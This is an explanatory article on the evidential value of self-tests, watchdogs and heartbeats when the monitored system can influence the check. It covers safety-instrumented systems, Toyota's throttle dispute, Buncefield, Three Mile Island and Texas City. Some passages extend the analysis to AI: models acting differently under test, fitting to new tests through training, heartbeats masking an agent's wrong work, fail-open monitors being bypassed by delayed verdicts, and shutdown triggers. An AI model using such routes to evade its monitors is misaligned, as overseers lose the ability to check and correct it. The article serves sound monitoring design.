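# Self-tests and health monitoring when the monitored system can influence the test

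## What does a self-test measure, and what does it take for granted?

A health check is any test, timer or report that people use to decide whether a system is working. Some health checks come from outside, as when a mechanic measures the thickness of a brake pad. Many more come from the monitored system, meaning the machine, program or AI being checked. For example, a car's computer turns on a warning light when it detects a problem with its own sensors, and a server sends a message every few seconds to show that it is still running. Self-testing is cheap, can run all day, and can check parts that an inspector could reach only by taking the machine apart. Its drawback is that the evidence about the system's condition passes through the system itself.

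Much of the theory of what such evidence is worth comes from industrial safety engineering, particularly work on safety-instrumented systems. These systems use sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong, and engineers keep them separate from the plant's normal controls. A safety-instrumented system may go years without having to act, and a seized shutdown valve looks the same as a working one until the plant needs it to close. Engineers therefore test these systems, and they must also quantify how much the testing achieves. The main rulebook is IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, first published in 1998.

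### The links of a health check

A chip that tests itself shows the basic steps. As Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes it, a built-in self-test produces test data, applies the data to a circuit, collects the output and verifies that the output is correct. Somebody, or some other machine, then has to do something with the answer. Written out in full, a health check is a chain of five links:

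- the test signal, the input or condition that the tester applies
- the response, what the monitored system does with it
- the reading, the value that the check returns
- the record, the stored or transmitted copy of that value
- the decision to repair, shut down or carry on

A gas detector can pass a test and still miss a real leak, even if every step of the test works correctly. A technician feeds test gas into the housing, the sensing element reacts, the electronics convert the reaction into a concentration, the maintenance log records a pass, and the plant keeps running. But Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, that if the test gas goes in through a special port, the test will not reveal a blockage of the main ports, through which gas from a real leak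 would have to enter.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) states the same idea formally. It defines a diagnostic test as a function from a set of possible failures, called its scope, to one of two outcomes. The outcome is PASS if no failure in the scope is active and FAIL otherwise. The blocked port is outside the scope. The model also allows for unreliable tests, by letting the outcome depend on the failures in the scope in any probabilistic way. But the outcome still depends only on those failures and on chance, while a reading that the monitored system can influence also depends on something else, such as whether a test is taking place.

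### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers sort failures by their effect and by whether anything reveals them. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the definitions from the process industry's version of the standard. A dangerous failure impedes or disables a safety action, and a safe failure triggers the action when it isn't needed. The label depends on what the component is for, so a valve's failure to close is dangerous if safety requires it shut and safe if safety requires it open. A detected failure is evident on its own or found by automatic diagnostics, while an undetected failure stays hidden. Dangerous undetected failures matter most in the calculations because they leave a plant without protection for the longest time.

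Diagnostic coverage, or DC, is the share of dangerous failures that a system's automatic tests detect. Write λD for the rate of all dangerous failures and λDD for the rate of the detected ones. Then

DC = λDD / λD

and the rate of dangerous undetected failures is λDU = λD × (1 − DC).

A self-test typically catches a lost signal, a value that has drifted out of range or a valve in the wrong position. No self-test catches every fault, as Hauge and colleagues stress, so plants also carry out periodic proof tests, usually by hand, to look for what the self-tests miss. Rausand notes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that coverage, by definition, does not include faults that only a proof test finds.

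A coverage figure is an estimate, and it is often too high. Hauge and colleagues complain that manufacturers often predict failure rates at least ten times lower than those seen in plants, and they list over-optimistic coverage as one of the reasons. The standard limits the coverage a designer may claim for each technique it lists. For designs the standard does not list, the only acceptable validation, according to a later article in Analog Devices' series, is to insert faults on purpose and see whether the diagnostics find them.

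A test's own results are a poor guide to its coverage. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report on defective processors in Google's data centres. Several times, their test programs seemed comprehensive because the rate of new detections was falling, but further testing found many defective chips that the earlier tests had missed. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million are defective but pass the manufacturer's tests, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. Around 1,000 per million produce wrong results while the program ends normally, with no error message.

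### One channel, one year

The usual measure of a safety function that a plant seldom calls on is its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work at the moment of need. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the standard approximation for one channel, meaning a single device with no spare beside it. Dangerous undetected failures arrive at a constant rate λDU, so a time t after the last proof test the chance that the device has already failed is roughly λDU × t. At the next proof test, after an interval T, the technician either finds the device working or repairs it, and the probability drops back to zero. Plotted over the years this makes a saw-tooth, and the average height of one tooth is

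PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λDU t dt = λDU × T / 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden failure can begin at any point between two proof tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval.

Engineers compare the result with a safety integrity level (SIL), which *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes as one of four discrete levels of requirement for a safety function. For functions needed less than once a year, SIL 1 allows an average probability of failure between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

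Suppose a device suffers dangerous failures at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, about one in 57 years. Its self-test has 90% coverage, and a technician proof-tests it once a year, every 8,760 hours. Dangerous failures that the self-test misses then occur at a rate of 2×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the average probability of failure is 2×10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or 8.8×10⁻⁴. This is about one failure in 1,140 demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. Just before each proof test, the probability is twice the average, which is in the SIL 2 range.

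If the same device returns a healthy reading in half of the failures its self-test should catch, coverage falls from 90% to 45%. Undetected failures then occur at 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour, and the average probability of failure rises to 4.8×10⁻³, or about one in 208 demands. The device drops to the SIL 2 range, although its hardware fails no more often than before.

The loss is so large because a failure lasts much longer when the self-test misses it. If a repair takes a day, a failure that the self-test reports leaves the plant exposed for 24 hours, assuming that someone acts on the report. If the self-test gives a false healthy reading instead, the failure remains until the yearly proof test, which takes 4,380 hours on average to come around.

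A thousand of these devices have about 17.5 dangerous failures a year in total. With an uncompromised self-test, the automatic alarms report about 16 of those and the proof tests find about two. With the compromised one, the alarms report eight and the proof tests find nearly ten. An operator who followed only the alarms would see them halve and might well conclude that the devices had improved. The proof tests would reveal the problem, provided that they do not rely on the same reading.

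That proviso is a strong one, because the formula also assumes a perfect proof test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator, lists reasons why real proof tests fall short. Testing would destroy some components, such as an explosion-suppression canister. Others cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, and sometimes the method does not detect every way the device can fail. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption of a perfect proof test overly optimistic for many applications.

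The 61508 Association adds a second term for the failures that both tests miss. It has the same form but uses the time until the device is replaced instead of the test interval. If the proof test finds 70% of the failures that the self-test misses, and the plant replaces the device after ten years, the example gives the following results.

| Self-test coverage | Share of the rest that the proof test finds | Average probability of failure on demand | Range |
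|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 8.8×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 45% | 100% | 4.8×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 70% | 3.2×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 45% | 70% | 1.8×10⁻² | SIL 1 |

Neither weakness alone costs more than one level here. Together they cost two.

Besides requiring a failure probability in the right range, IEC 61508 limits the level a device may claim according to its safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. Like the probability, this fraction depends on the self-test's coverage. If the example device has as many safe failures as dangerous ones, its fraction is 95% when the self-test reports accurately and 72.5% when it is compromised. Under the limits Rausand tabulates, a complex device in a single channel may claim at most SIL 2 at 95% and SIL 1 at 72.5%.

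### When a failure affects its own test

The example breaks an implicit assumption of the formula, that a failure does not affect the test meant to detect it. The formula treats coverage as a fixed fraction that the designer determines in advance, as though the test were separate from the device. But a self-test runs on the device's own circuits, draws on its power supply and often reports through its processor. Whether the test still works when one of these parts has a fault depends on the design.

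*Reliable System Specification for Self-Checking Data-Paths* (2007) examines hardware that checks each calculation with a related one. For example, after adding a and b to get c, the hardware can subtract a from c and check that the result is b. If the same faulty unit does both calculations, the second error can cancel the first. Suppose a four-bit unit, which counts from 0 to 15 and then wraps around, has the output line worth eight stuck at zero. For 5 + 3, the unit returns 0 instead of 8. The check then computes 0 − 5, which wraps around to 11, and the stuck line turns 11 into 3. This matches b, so the wrong answer passes.

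In practice, this may happen less often than the toy case suggests. Mitra and colleagues consider the objection that rerunning the same instructions on a defective chip would repeat the same wrong result. They answer that this is not a major concern in complex processors, because the chip's internal state differs between runs, so the errors usually differ too. Varying the instructions helps further. This suggests that a self-check can be useful even on faulty hardware, but the evidence concerns manufacturing defects, which have no systematic tendency to produce matching errors.

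Google's data show that a failure can also affect its own test by being absent while the test runs. Google returns a small, hand-picked share of its defective chips to their makers for analysis, and in 36% of cases the maker cannot reproduce any failure. Some of these chips may be sound, since engineers cannot always tell which chip caused a machine to fail. But Mitra and colleagues say that defective chips often pass when makers rerun their manufacturing tests, even under a wider range of conditions. A defect may show only at a certain voltage, temperature or clock speed, or only under a workload the maker cannot run.

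Hauge and colleagues use the term "test-independent failures" for failures that no routine test will reveal, and they add a fixed probability for them to the formula's result. One of their examples is a valve whose actuator is strong enough to close it in every regular test but too weak to close it against the high pressure of a real emergency. Adding a constant is sensible when the gap between test and emergency stays the same from year to year and someone has a basis for estimating its size. These conditions may not hold when a system can influence its own test.

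### Routes and origins of influence

There are three routes by which a monitored system can influence a health check, and each breaks the chain at a different link.

The monitored system can recognise the test and respond differently than it would in ordinary use. The response is then genuine and the reading accurate, but they give little evidence of how the system behaves once the test is over. The weak valve is an example. It doesn't recognise anything in the everyday sense, but the low pressure in the line during the test is enough to make it respond differently than it would in an emergency.

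It can change the reading. The response is bad and the value that comes back is good, as with the faulty adder.

The monitored system can also change the record, so that the check returns a correct reading but the copy that reaches the decision-maker is altered or missing. This can also happen by accident. Silent errors can corrupt a computer's metadata, according to Mitra and colleagues, and one defective chip can spoil calculations on other machines. A log of test results can be corrupted in the same way.

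The influence can have three origins. The first is an accidental fault, as in all the cases so far. The second is the maker's design. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software weakened the emission controls on the road but let the cars pass the official test. The third is learned behaviour. Training shapes most of what an AI model does, so a model can come to act differently under test without anyone programming it to. Any route of influence can have any of these origins. For example, a log can lose its bad entries because of a memory fault, code the manufacturer added, or behaviour a model learned in training.

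A monitored system influences a check, in this sense, when the reading depends on something about the system other than the condition the check is supposed to measure. This does not require intent. If half of the detectable failures are reported as healthy, the formula gives an average probability of failure of 4.8×10⁻³, whether the cause is corrosion or fraud.

The origin of a failure affects whether "half" is a meaningful number. Random hardware failures occur one device at a time, so across a large fleet the self-test detects a stable fraction of them. The standard calls a fault in the design a systematic failure. In Lundteigen's account, such a failure follows from a pre-existing fault, occurs consistently under particular conditions, and can be removed only by changing the design, the procedure or whatever else caused it. If a design prevents the self-test from detecting one kind of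 failure, it does so in every unit, and coverage for that failure is zero across the fleet. Learned behaviour resembles a design fault in this respect, since copies of a model share what the model learned, but it is harder to bound because no specification lists the conditions that bring it out.

Origin also affects how long an improved test stays good. If the technician starts testing the weak valve at full pressure, it will still fail next year. But a manufacturer can study the new procedure and design around it, and further training can fit a model to a new test if passing earns reward. A coverage figure from last year's fault-insertion trials is of little use in either of these last two cases.

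## What can a watchdog or heartbeat prove about a system?

A self-test can't report a fault if the system has stopped altogether. A watchdog covers this case by treating silence as a fault. It is a timer that the monitored system must keep restarting before it runs out. If the timer runs out, the watchdog resets the processor or puts the machine into a safe state. A heartbeat applies the same idea at a distance. A program sends a message every few seconds, and a receiver elsewhere acts when the messages stop.

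A missing heartbeat usually means something is wrong. If the heartbeat keeps arriving, how much it proves depends on how much of the system has to work to produce it.

### What each design detects

Suppose a controller's program repeatedly runs through ten routines, taking 20 milliseconds per round. The simplest watchdog has a timeout of, say, 100 milliseconds and accepts any signal that arrives sooner. It detects a stopped processor or a program caught in an endless loop. But a program that takes 60 milliseconds per round still passes, and so does one that skips half its routines but sends the signal anyway. Table A.10 in part 2 of IEC 61508 lets a designer claim only low coverage of program-sequence failures for this design. Low coverage means 60%, compared with 90% for medium and 99% for high, so even at the maximum claim, 40 in every 100 dangerous failures of this kind go undetected.

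The claim also requires the timer to have its own clock. A watchdog that shares the processor's clock, memory and power supply can fail along with the processor without raising an alarm, as In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* explains.

A windowed watchdog rejects signals that arrive too early as well as those that arrive too late. With a window of 15 to 25 milliseconds, it catches the 60-millisecond round and a program that skips most of its routines and finishes in 5 milliseconds. It does not detect routines that run in the wrong order if their total time falls within the window. The standard allows medium coverage for this type of watchdog.

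A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a changing number and accepts only the correct reply within the correct time window. This catches an output line that happens to pulse at the right rate, as well as many faults in arithmetic and memory. Even when the replies are correct, the controller's ordinary routines may not have run. Table A.10 has no row for this design, so the designer has to support any coverage figure with fault-insertion tests.

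Designs with the table's high grade check timing and program sequence together. In an example from Analog Devices, each routine writes its own code word into a list, and after the last routine the program signals a windowed watchdog only if the list is correct. This method detects a routine that is skipped or runs out of order, but not one that runs in its proper place and calculates the wrong result.

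Analog Devices argues that a question-and-answer watchdog can cover more than this, because a correct reply shows that the processor can still calculate. That is a good argument where the worry is a broken processor. But a correct reply doesn't show that the processor has finished its work, so a designer who also needs to know that has to check it separately.

### One exchange, step by step

Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) describes a chip that drives an electric motor in a car and also monitors the microcontroller that commands the motor. One exchange goes like this:

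1. The microcontroller requests a question, and the chip returns a number, for example 8.
2. The microcontroller puts the number through a fixed series of arithmetic operations and gets four one-byte answers. For 8 they are D2, 22, DD and 2D in hexadecimal notation.
3. It sends the first three answers in a first time window and the fourth in a second one.
4. If all four are correct, in order and on time, the chip lowers a failure counter by one and issues a new question. Here the next one is 12, and its answers are 58, A8, 57 and A7.
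5. If anything is wrong, the chip raises the counter by one and repeats the question. When the counter reaches a set limit, the chip can switch off the motor's power transistors.

In binary, the answers 2D and D2 have opposite bits in every position, as do DD and 22, so a data line stuck at zero or one corrupts at least one answer in each pair. The faulty adder in the earlier example passed its own check because its two errors cancelled. That cannot happen here because the chip compares each answer with a value stored in the chip itself.

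The counter allows for brief disturbances but delays the chip's response. With windows of 5.5 and 2.2 milliseconds and a limit of five, a fault can last up to 5 × (5.5 + 2.2), or 38.5 milliseconds, before the chip acts.

There are only sixteen possible questions, so all the answers fit into 64 bytes. Texas Instruments prints the full table and suggests that designers who need less coverage store it and look up the answers instead of computing them. The watchdog chip cannot distinguish a stored answer from a computed one. With the stored table, a correct reply shows that the processor can read a number, fetch four bytes and send them on time, but no longer shows that its arithmetic works.

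### When a timer does the answering

The replies have to arrive on schedule, and Texas Instruments notes that designers typically send them from a timer interrupt or a critical loop. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current work, run a short routine and then resume.

Suppose the interrupt comes every 10 milliseconds and its routine always restarts the watchdog. If the main program gets stuck waiting for a sensor value that never arrives, the processor still suspends it at each interrupt, restarts the watchdog, and then resumes it. This can continue for as long as the car has power. A windowed watchdog doesn't detect the fault either, because a hardware timer triggers the restarts at more regular intervals than a working program would. A question-and-answer watchdog also misses it if the interrupt routine fetches the answers.

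When a timer interrupt restarts the watchdog, the signal proves only that the clock is running, the processor still accepts interrupts and one short routine is intact. Using an interrupt is harmless in itself, but the routine is at fault if it restarts the watchdog without first checking that the main program has made progress.

### Three levels in an engine controller

Engine controllers deal with this by layering checks, commonly in the three levels of E-Gas, a scheme that German carmakers developed. Level 1 is the ordinary control program, which reads the pedal, sets the throttle and checks its own sensors. Level 2 runs on the same processor, separately calculates how much torque the pedal position permits, and intervenes if the engine delivers more. Level 3 includes a second chip that exchanges questions and answers with the processor. The correct answers depend on Level 2's code having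 run, and if they don't arrive, the second chip can cut power to the throttle.

Level 2 should therefore detect a calculation error in Level 1, and Level 3 should detect a processor fault that disables Level 2. All three levels miss a false pedal reading that looks valid, because they use the same sensors to determine what the driver wants.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

Toyota replaced the Camry's mechanical throttle linkage with electronics in the 2002 model year. After complaints that cars accelerated on their own, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes a 2005 Camry in which a main processor and a second processor monitor each other's watchdog pulses. The power supply monitors the second processor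 and can reset both processors. Restarting the main processor takes about 94 milliseconds, which is too short for a driver to notice.

NASA's engineers hypothesized two faults that could open the throttle wide and leave no trouble code. One was a pair of sensor failures that together produced the signals of a pressed pedal. The other was a software malfunction that opened the throttle while the main processor kept controlling fuel and ignition, servicing the watchdog and exchanging normal messages with the second processor. The engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way the second fault could happen and found none. NASA concluded in 2011 that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

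The U.S. Department of Transportation's public announcement, *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011), was less guarded, stating that no electronic flaw in Toyota's vehicles could produce high-speed unintended acceleration. Toyota welcomed the findings and praised the rigour of the analysis in a statement that Lexus Enthusiast (2011) reprinted.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard Bookout v. Toyota, a case about a fatal Camry crash. Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, testified for the plaintiffs after about 18 months of work on Toyota's source code. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for that testimony, reports that a timer interrupt restarted the watchdog, which is the flaw described above. It also lists what happened when each of the main processor's 24 tasks died.

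| Result when the task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog reset the processor | 1 |
| The engine stalled through some other check or mechanically | 4 |
| A fail-safe acted, but only if the driver changed the position of a pedal | 4 |
| Nothing detected it in at least one vehicle test | 15 |

Eight of the fifteen undetected tasks control the spark for single cylinders, so a driver would probably notice a rough engine without any alarm. The task that mattered most in court, which Barr called Task X, converted the pedal position into a throttle angle and contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped running, the software that drives the throttle motor kept following the last command. In one vehicle test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

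Toyota's expert replied that the system had several layers of protection, including the brake echo check on the second processor. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), if Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the second processor would detect the inconsistency within about 200 milliseconds and force the throttle to idle. Barr objected that a driver who was already braking when the task died would have to release the brake completely before the check acted, which few people would do in a runaway car. Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' experts, recounts that Toyota blamed driver error for the crash. Toyota had also asked a federal court to strike Barr's report from a separate case, according to *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013).

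The jury found against Toyota. Barr later wrote that the team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for (post reproduced in Benjaminson, 2014). The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article calls Barr's theory of the crash not credible. It argues that the throttle was probably at idle on the exit ramp, where Barr placed the start of the acceleration, because the driver had braked for the exit. The article's author had not seen the source code, and the author's company had since taken work from several carmakers.

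Whether a dead task caused this crash is still disputed, and Barr conceded that nobody could identify the specific defect with certainty. The claim about the watchdog is easier to defend because it rests on the code and on tests that deliberately killed tasks. One side of a lawsuit produced those tests, but Barr noted that Toyota's expert had not rebutted the watchdog analysis.

The watchdog's weakness also affects an argument Toyota had made to NASA. The company could not directly detect a stack overflow, in which a program's working memory outgrows its space and overwrites other data. It reasoned that an overflow would corrupt memory and cause misbehaviour, which would trigger a watchdog reset. Because no reset had occurred in testing, Toyota concluded that no overflow had occurred. If the watchdog responds to the death of only one task in 24, this inference is weak. Barr calculated that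 the software could fill 94% of the stack, against the 41% Toyota had reported to NASA. Event recorders in cars on the road did not log resets, so their data could not settle the question either.

### What a continuing signal is worth

Barr's count allows a rough estimate of how much a quiet watchdog should reassure anyone. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that one task has died at 1% and considers each of the 24 tasks equally likely to be the dead one. Since the watchdog stays quiet for 23 of them,

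P(dead task | quiet watchdog) = (0.01 × 23/24) / (0.01 × 23/24 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0096

The chance falls from 1% to 0.96%. Another hour without an alarm, or even a million more signals from the same interrupt, hardly lowers it further, because the failures that let the first signal through let the later ones through too.

Heartbeats between computers have the same weakness. Programmers often send them from a background thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main work, because a long job would otherwise delay the message and cause a false alarm. The thread keeps sending even when the job is stuck waiting for a locked file or is writing wrong figures into a database. The heartbeat therefore shows only that the machine has power, the network works and one thread is running.

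The program that listens for the heartbeat may also fail along with the sender. CentOS's *About external watchdogs* explains that systemd, the Linux program that starts and supervises other programs, can restart a service that fails to respond in time. It cannot replace an external watchdog, however, because a crash of the operating system's core kills systemd too.

The more capable a system is, the less its answer to a watchdog proves that it is doing its main job. A small controller that can still answer an arithmetic question is probably in fair condition, since the faults that spoil its main task often spoil the arithmetic too. A large server has enough spare capacity to answer any such question while its main job fails. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and its heartbeat may come from the program around the model and continue while the model works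 on the wrong thing. Asking the model is not enough. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The same is true of a model's statement that its work is on track.

### Tying the answer to the work

The first improvement is to have every active task check in with the watchdog, as EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware* recommends. Commonly, each task sets a flag when it completes a round. A supervising routine restarts the watchdog only if every flag is set, then clears them all. A timer interrupt can safely run this routine. If Task X had been part of such a scheme, its flag would have stayed clear after it stopped running, leading to a reset.

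A stronger version makes the answer depend on the work. Suppose a simple controller has three routines, which read the pedal, set the throttle and compare the two. The watchdog sends it a question, a number from 0 to 15, which becomes the starting value. When each routine finishes, it multiplies the current value by 3, adds its own number (1, 2 or 3) and keeps the remainder after division by 16. For the question 8, the value becomes 9, then 13, then 10, which is the correct answer. The result is 14 if the second routine doesn't run, and 0 if the first two run in the wrong order.

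A system that skips the second routine still gives the right answer to two of the sixteen questions, 2 and 10, by coincidence. The fault then goes undetected until the next question, so the questions need to vary. Practical designs use larger numbers to make these coincidences rare.

A correct answer to a watchdog's challenge shows only that the processor reached the end of each routine, and a routine can finish with a wrong result. The monitored system also holds every number needed for the answer, so a program could compute it without running the routines. Cryptographic challenges make answers harder for an outsider to forge, but they don't by themselves show that the routines ran.

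To narrow the gap further, the watchdog has to check the effects of the work. Barr proposed that the Camry's second processor reset the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. This check doesn't depend on which task has died or why. Barr put the added cost per car at zero, because the second processor already received the necessary signals and had room for the instructions.

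Similarly, a standby copy of a database can include in each heartbeat the number of the last transaction it has applied, and the receiver can compare that number with the main database's count. If the copy is running but stuck, its number stops rising, and the receiver can detect this within seconds. A faulty copy could still report a number it had not reached, and ruling that out would require reading some of its data.

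### Responding to silence

A system's designer must decide in advance what happens when an expected signal fails to arrive. Ferrando defines two basic policies for monitors of AI agents. A fail-open system lets an operation proceed when the monitor gives no usable verdict, and a fail-closed system blocks it or takes some other preventive step. Fail-closed works only where the monitor can hold the operation until it reaches a verdict, since a later verdict cannot prevent the operation.

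Fail-closed designs improve safety but also cause false trips. Suppose a machine sends a heartbeat every second and the network randomly loses one message in a thousand. A receiver that shuts the machine down after a single missing message will do so falsely about 86 times a day. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, the chance of a false trip is one in a billion at any given second, or about one false trip every 32 years. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true rate would be higher. Waiting for three missing messages also means the receiver takes two seconds longer to notice a real failure.

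How long the receiver can safely wait depends on the hazard. The rule for cars, according to CentOS, is that the time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the fault takes to become dangerous. According to EDN, Toyota's processor could be overloaded for up to 1.5 seconds before the watchdog reset it. At 68 mph, a car covers about 46 metres in that time.

Stopping can also be dangerous, so many systems respond to faults in stages. NASA describes Toyota's fail-safe modes as a balance between the hazards of stranding a vehicle and letting it move. A failed pedal sensor limits the throttle so the driver can still reach the roadside, while more serious faults shut the engine off. Barr thought the brake echo check should not have stalled the car, because a reset would have been safer and barely noticeable.

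The choice between fail-open and fail-closed changes when the monitored system can influence the signal. Under fail-open, delaying or blocking the monitor's verdict removes the restriction. Under fail-closed, suppressing the heartbeat can stop the machine, which may be the harm an attacker wants. The watchdog's settings also need protection. In Texas Instruments' motor chip, the watchdog is off by default, and a setting meant for debugging keeps the motor drive active after a watchdog fault. The chip locks the watchdog's settings once it leaves its diagnostic state, so a fault in the microcontroller cannot change them while the motor is running.

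Some systems start an activity when a heartbeat stops. For example, a standby server takes over when the main server's heartbeats stop. If only the network between them has failed, both servers may then accept orders and overwrite each other's records. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) raises a harder case, in which a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an AI agent. Evaluators who stop the agent because it is behaving unsafely would then trigger the task. Lu proposes disabling the trigger before stopping the agent and, if a service has to continue, having a trusted replacement take over first. An independent verifier then checks for any remaining processes, pending tasks and access permissions.

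## How have industrial safety systems looked healthy while they were failing?

Watchdogs and heartbeats deal with equipment that goes silent. In four well-known accidents, the equipment kept producing normal-looking readings or status lights, and the people in charge had reasons to believe them. Each time, another measurement contradicted them, but the people who needed to compare the two did not or could not.

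### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres and had two protections against overfilling. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. If the petrol rose too far, a separate high-level switch was supposed to sound an alarm and close the incoming pipelines.

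The level gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 03:05, according to *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators of major industrial hazards in England and Wales. The tank kept filling, but the level on the screen stopped rising. The gauge's three high-level alarms all depended on its reading, which stayed below their thresholds. Supervisors usually filled tanks until an alarm sounded, so nothing prompted them to look. The tank's window was also at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01. The blast injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

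Comparing the gauge with the flow into the tank would have shown that the gauge was stuck. Until shortly before the explosion, the pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, enough to fill about 1.5% of the tank's capacity every ten minutes. An alarm for an unchanging reading during filling could have sounded by about 03:15, more than two hours before the tank overflowed. Later versions of the gauging system offered such an alarm.

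At Buncefield, however, the control room did not receive the flow rate for this pipeline. Supervisors could in theory calculate it from how fast the level on the tank's gauge was rising, but the gauge was stuck, so the calculation would have given a flow of zero.

The high-level switch failed because of its own test mechanism. If the tank's floating lid rose high enough, it would lift a weight hanging from the switch, the weight would lift a magnet, and the magnet would trip an electrical contact. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever that lifted the magnet directly. This tested the contact and the alarm circuit but not the lid or the weight.

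The lever also had a lower position, for tanks where the switch warned of low levels. On Tank 912, leaving the lever there disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer had not explained how important the padlock was, and the installer's staff thought it was there to prevent tampering. Nobody fitted it, so the lever could drop after a test.

The next test would not reveal the problem, because raising the lever set off the alarm as usual. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warns that a switch of this type can appear to work when tested but not work in normal use.

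The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, but nobody found out why it stuck. Because the reading recovered each time, nobody recorded the fault in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

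Having two protections also encouraged staff to neglect both. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently disabled, so each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. The Competent Authority criticises the managers for never examining the two weaknesses together. Independent auditors who visited the site looked at whether safety systems existed but did not check whether they worked.

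### Three Mile Island: a light that followed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting the reactor's cooling water escape. A light in the control room led operators to think the valve had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only whether the controls had sent the signal to close, not the valve's position.

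The plant had installed this light because the valve had stuck open about a year earlier, but the light could not detect that fault. A test that sent the valve a command and checked whether the light responded would have passed even with the valve jammed. A position sensor on the valve or a flow meter in the pipe behind it would have detected the problem.

BTW Media lists other available evidence of the leak: a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, a sump filling in the containment building, rising radiation there and falling pressure in the cooling system. No instrument combined these signs to show that the valve was open or that the reactor was losing water. About two hours and 22 minutes passed before operators closed a second valve downstream and stopped the leak.

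A second reading seemed to confirm the indicator light. Operators judged the amount of water in the cooling system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. This works while the water stays liquid, but once it began to boil, the pressurizer level rose even though the cooling system was losing water. The operators had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The Commission found that the operators had never received specific training in the dangers of boiling in the reactor core.

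The light and the pressurizer level agreed, but both were misleading. Their agreement was weak evidence because neither instrument measured whether water was leaving through the valve.

### Texas City: a level reading that followed the temperature

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall. The tower should have held only a few feet of liquid at the bottom, but in a little over three hours they filled it to the top without realising. The overflow ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), gives both the reading on the operator's screen and the true level, which investigators calculated afterwards.

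| Time | Reading (share of the transmitter's range) | Level the reading implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter measured the liquid level over a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It weighed a cylinder that hung in the liquid. As the liquid rose, it buoyed the cylinder up more, so the cylinder seemed to weigh less. Once the liquid covered the cylinder completely, a further rise made no difference, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density.

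When CSB's investigators tested the transmitter, they found that a fully covered cylinder would give a reading of 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity of 0.705, meaning 0.705 times the density of water. In a lighter liquid, the reading fell in proportion:

reading = 100% × specific gravity / 0.705

Liquids become less dense as they warm up. When the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base was at 300°F and had a specific gravity of about 0.55. The formula then gives 78%, which is what the operator saw. The level reading was in effect tracking temperature, and it fell because the furnace was heating the liquid.

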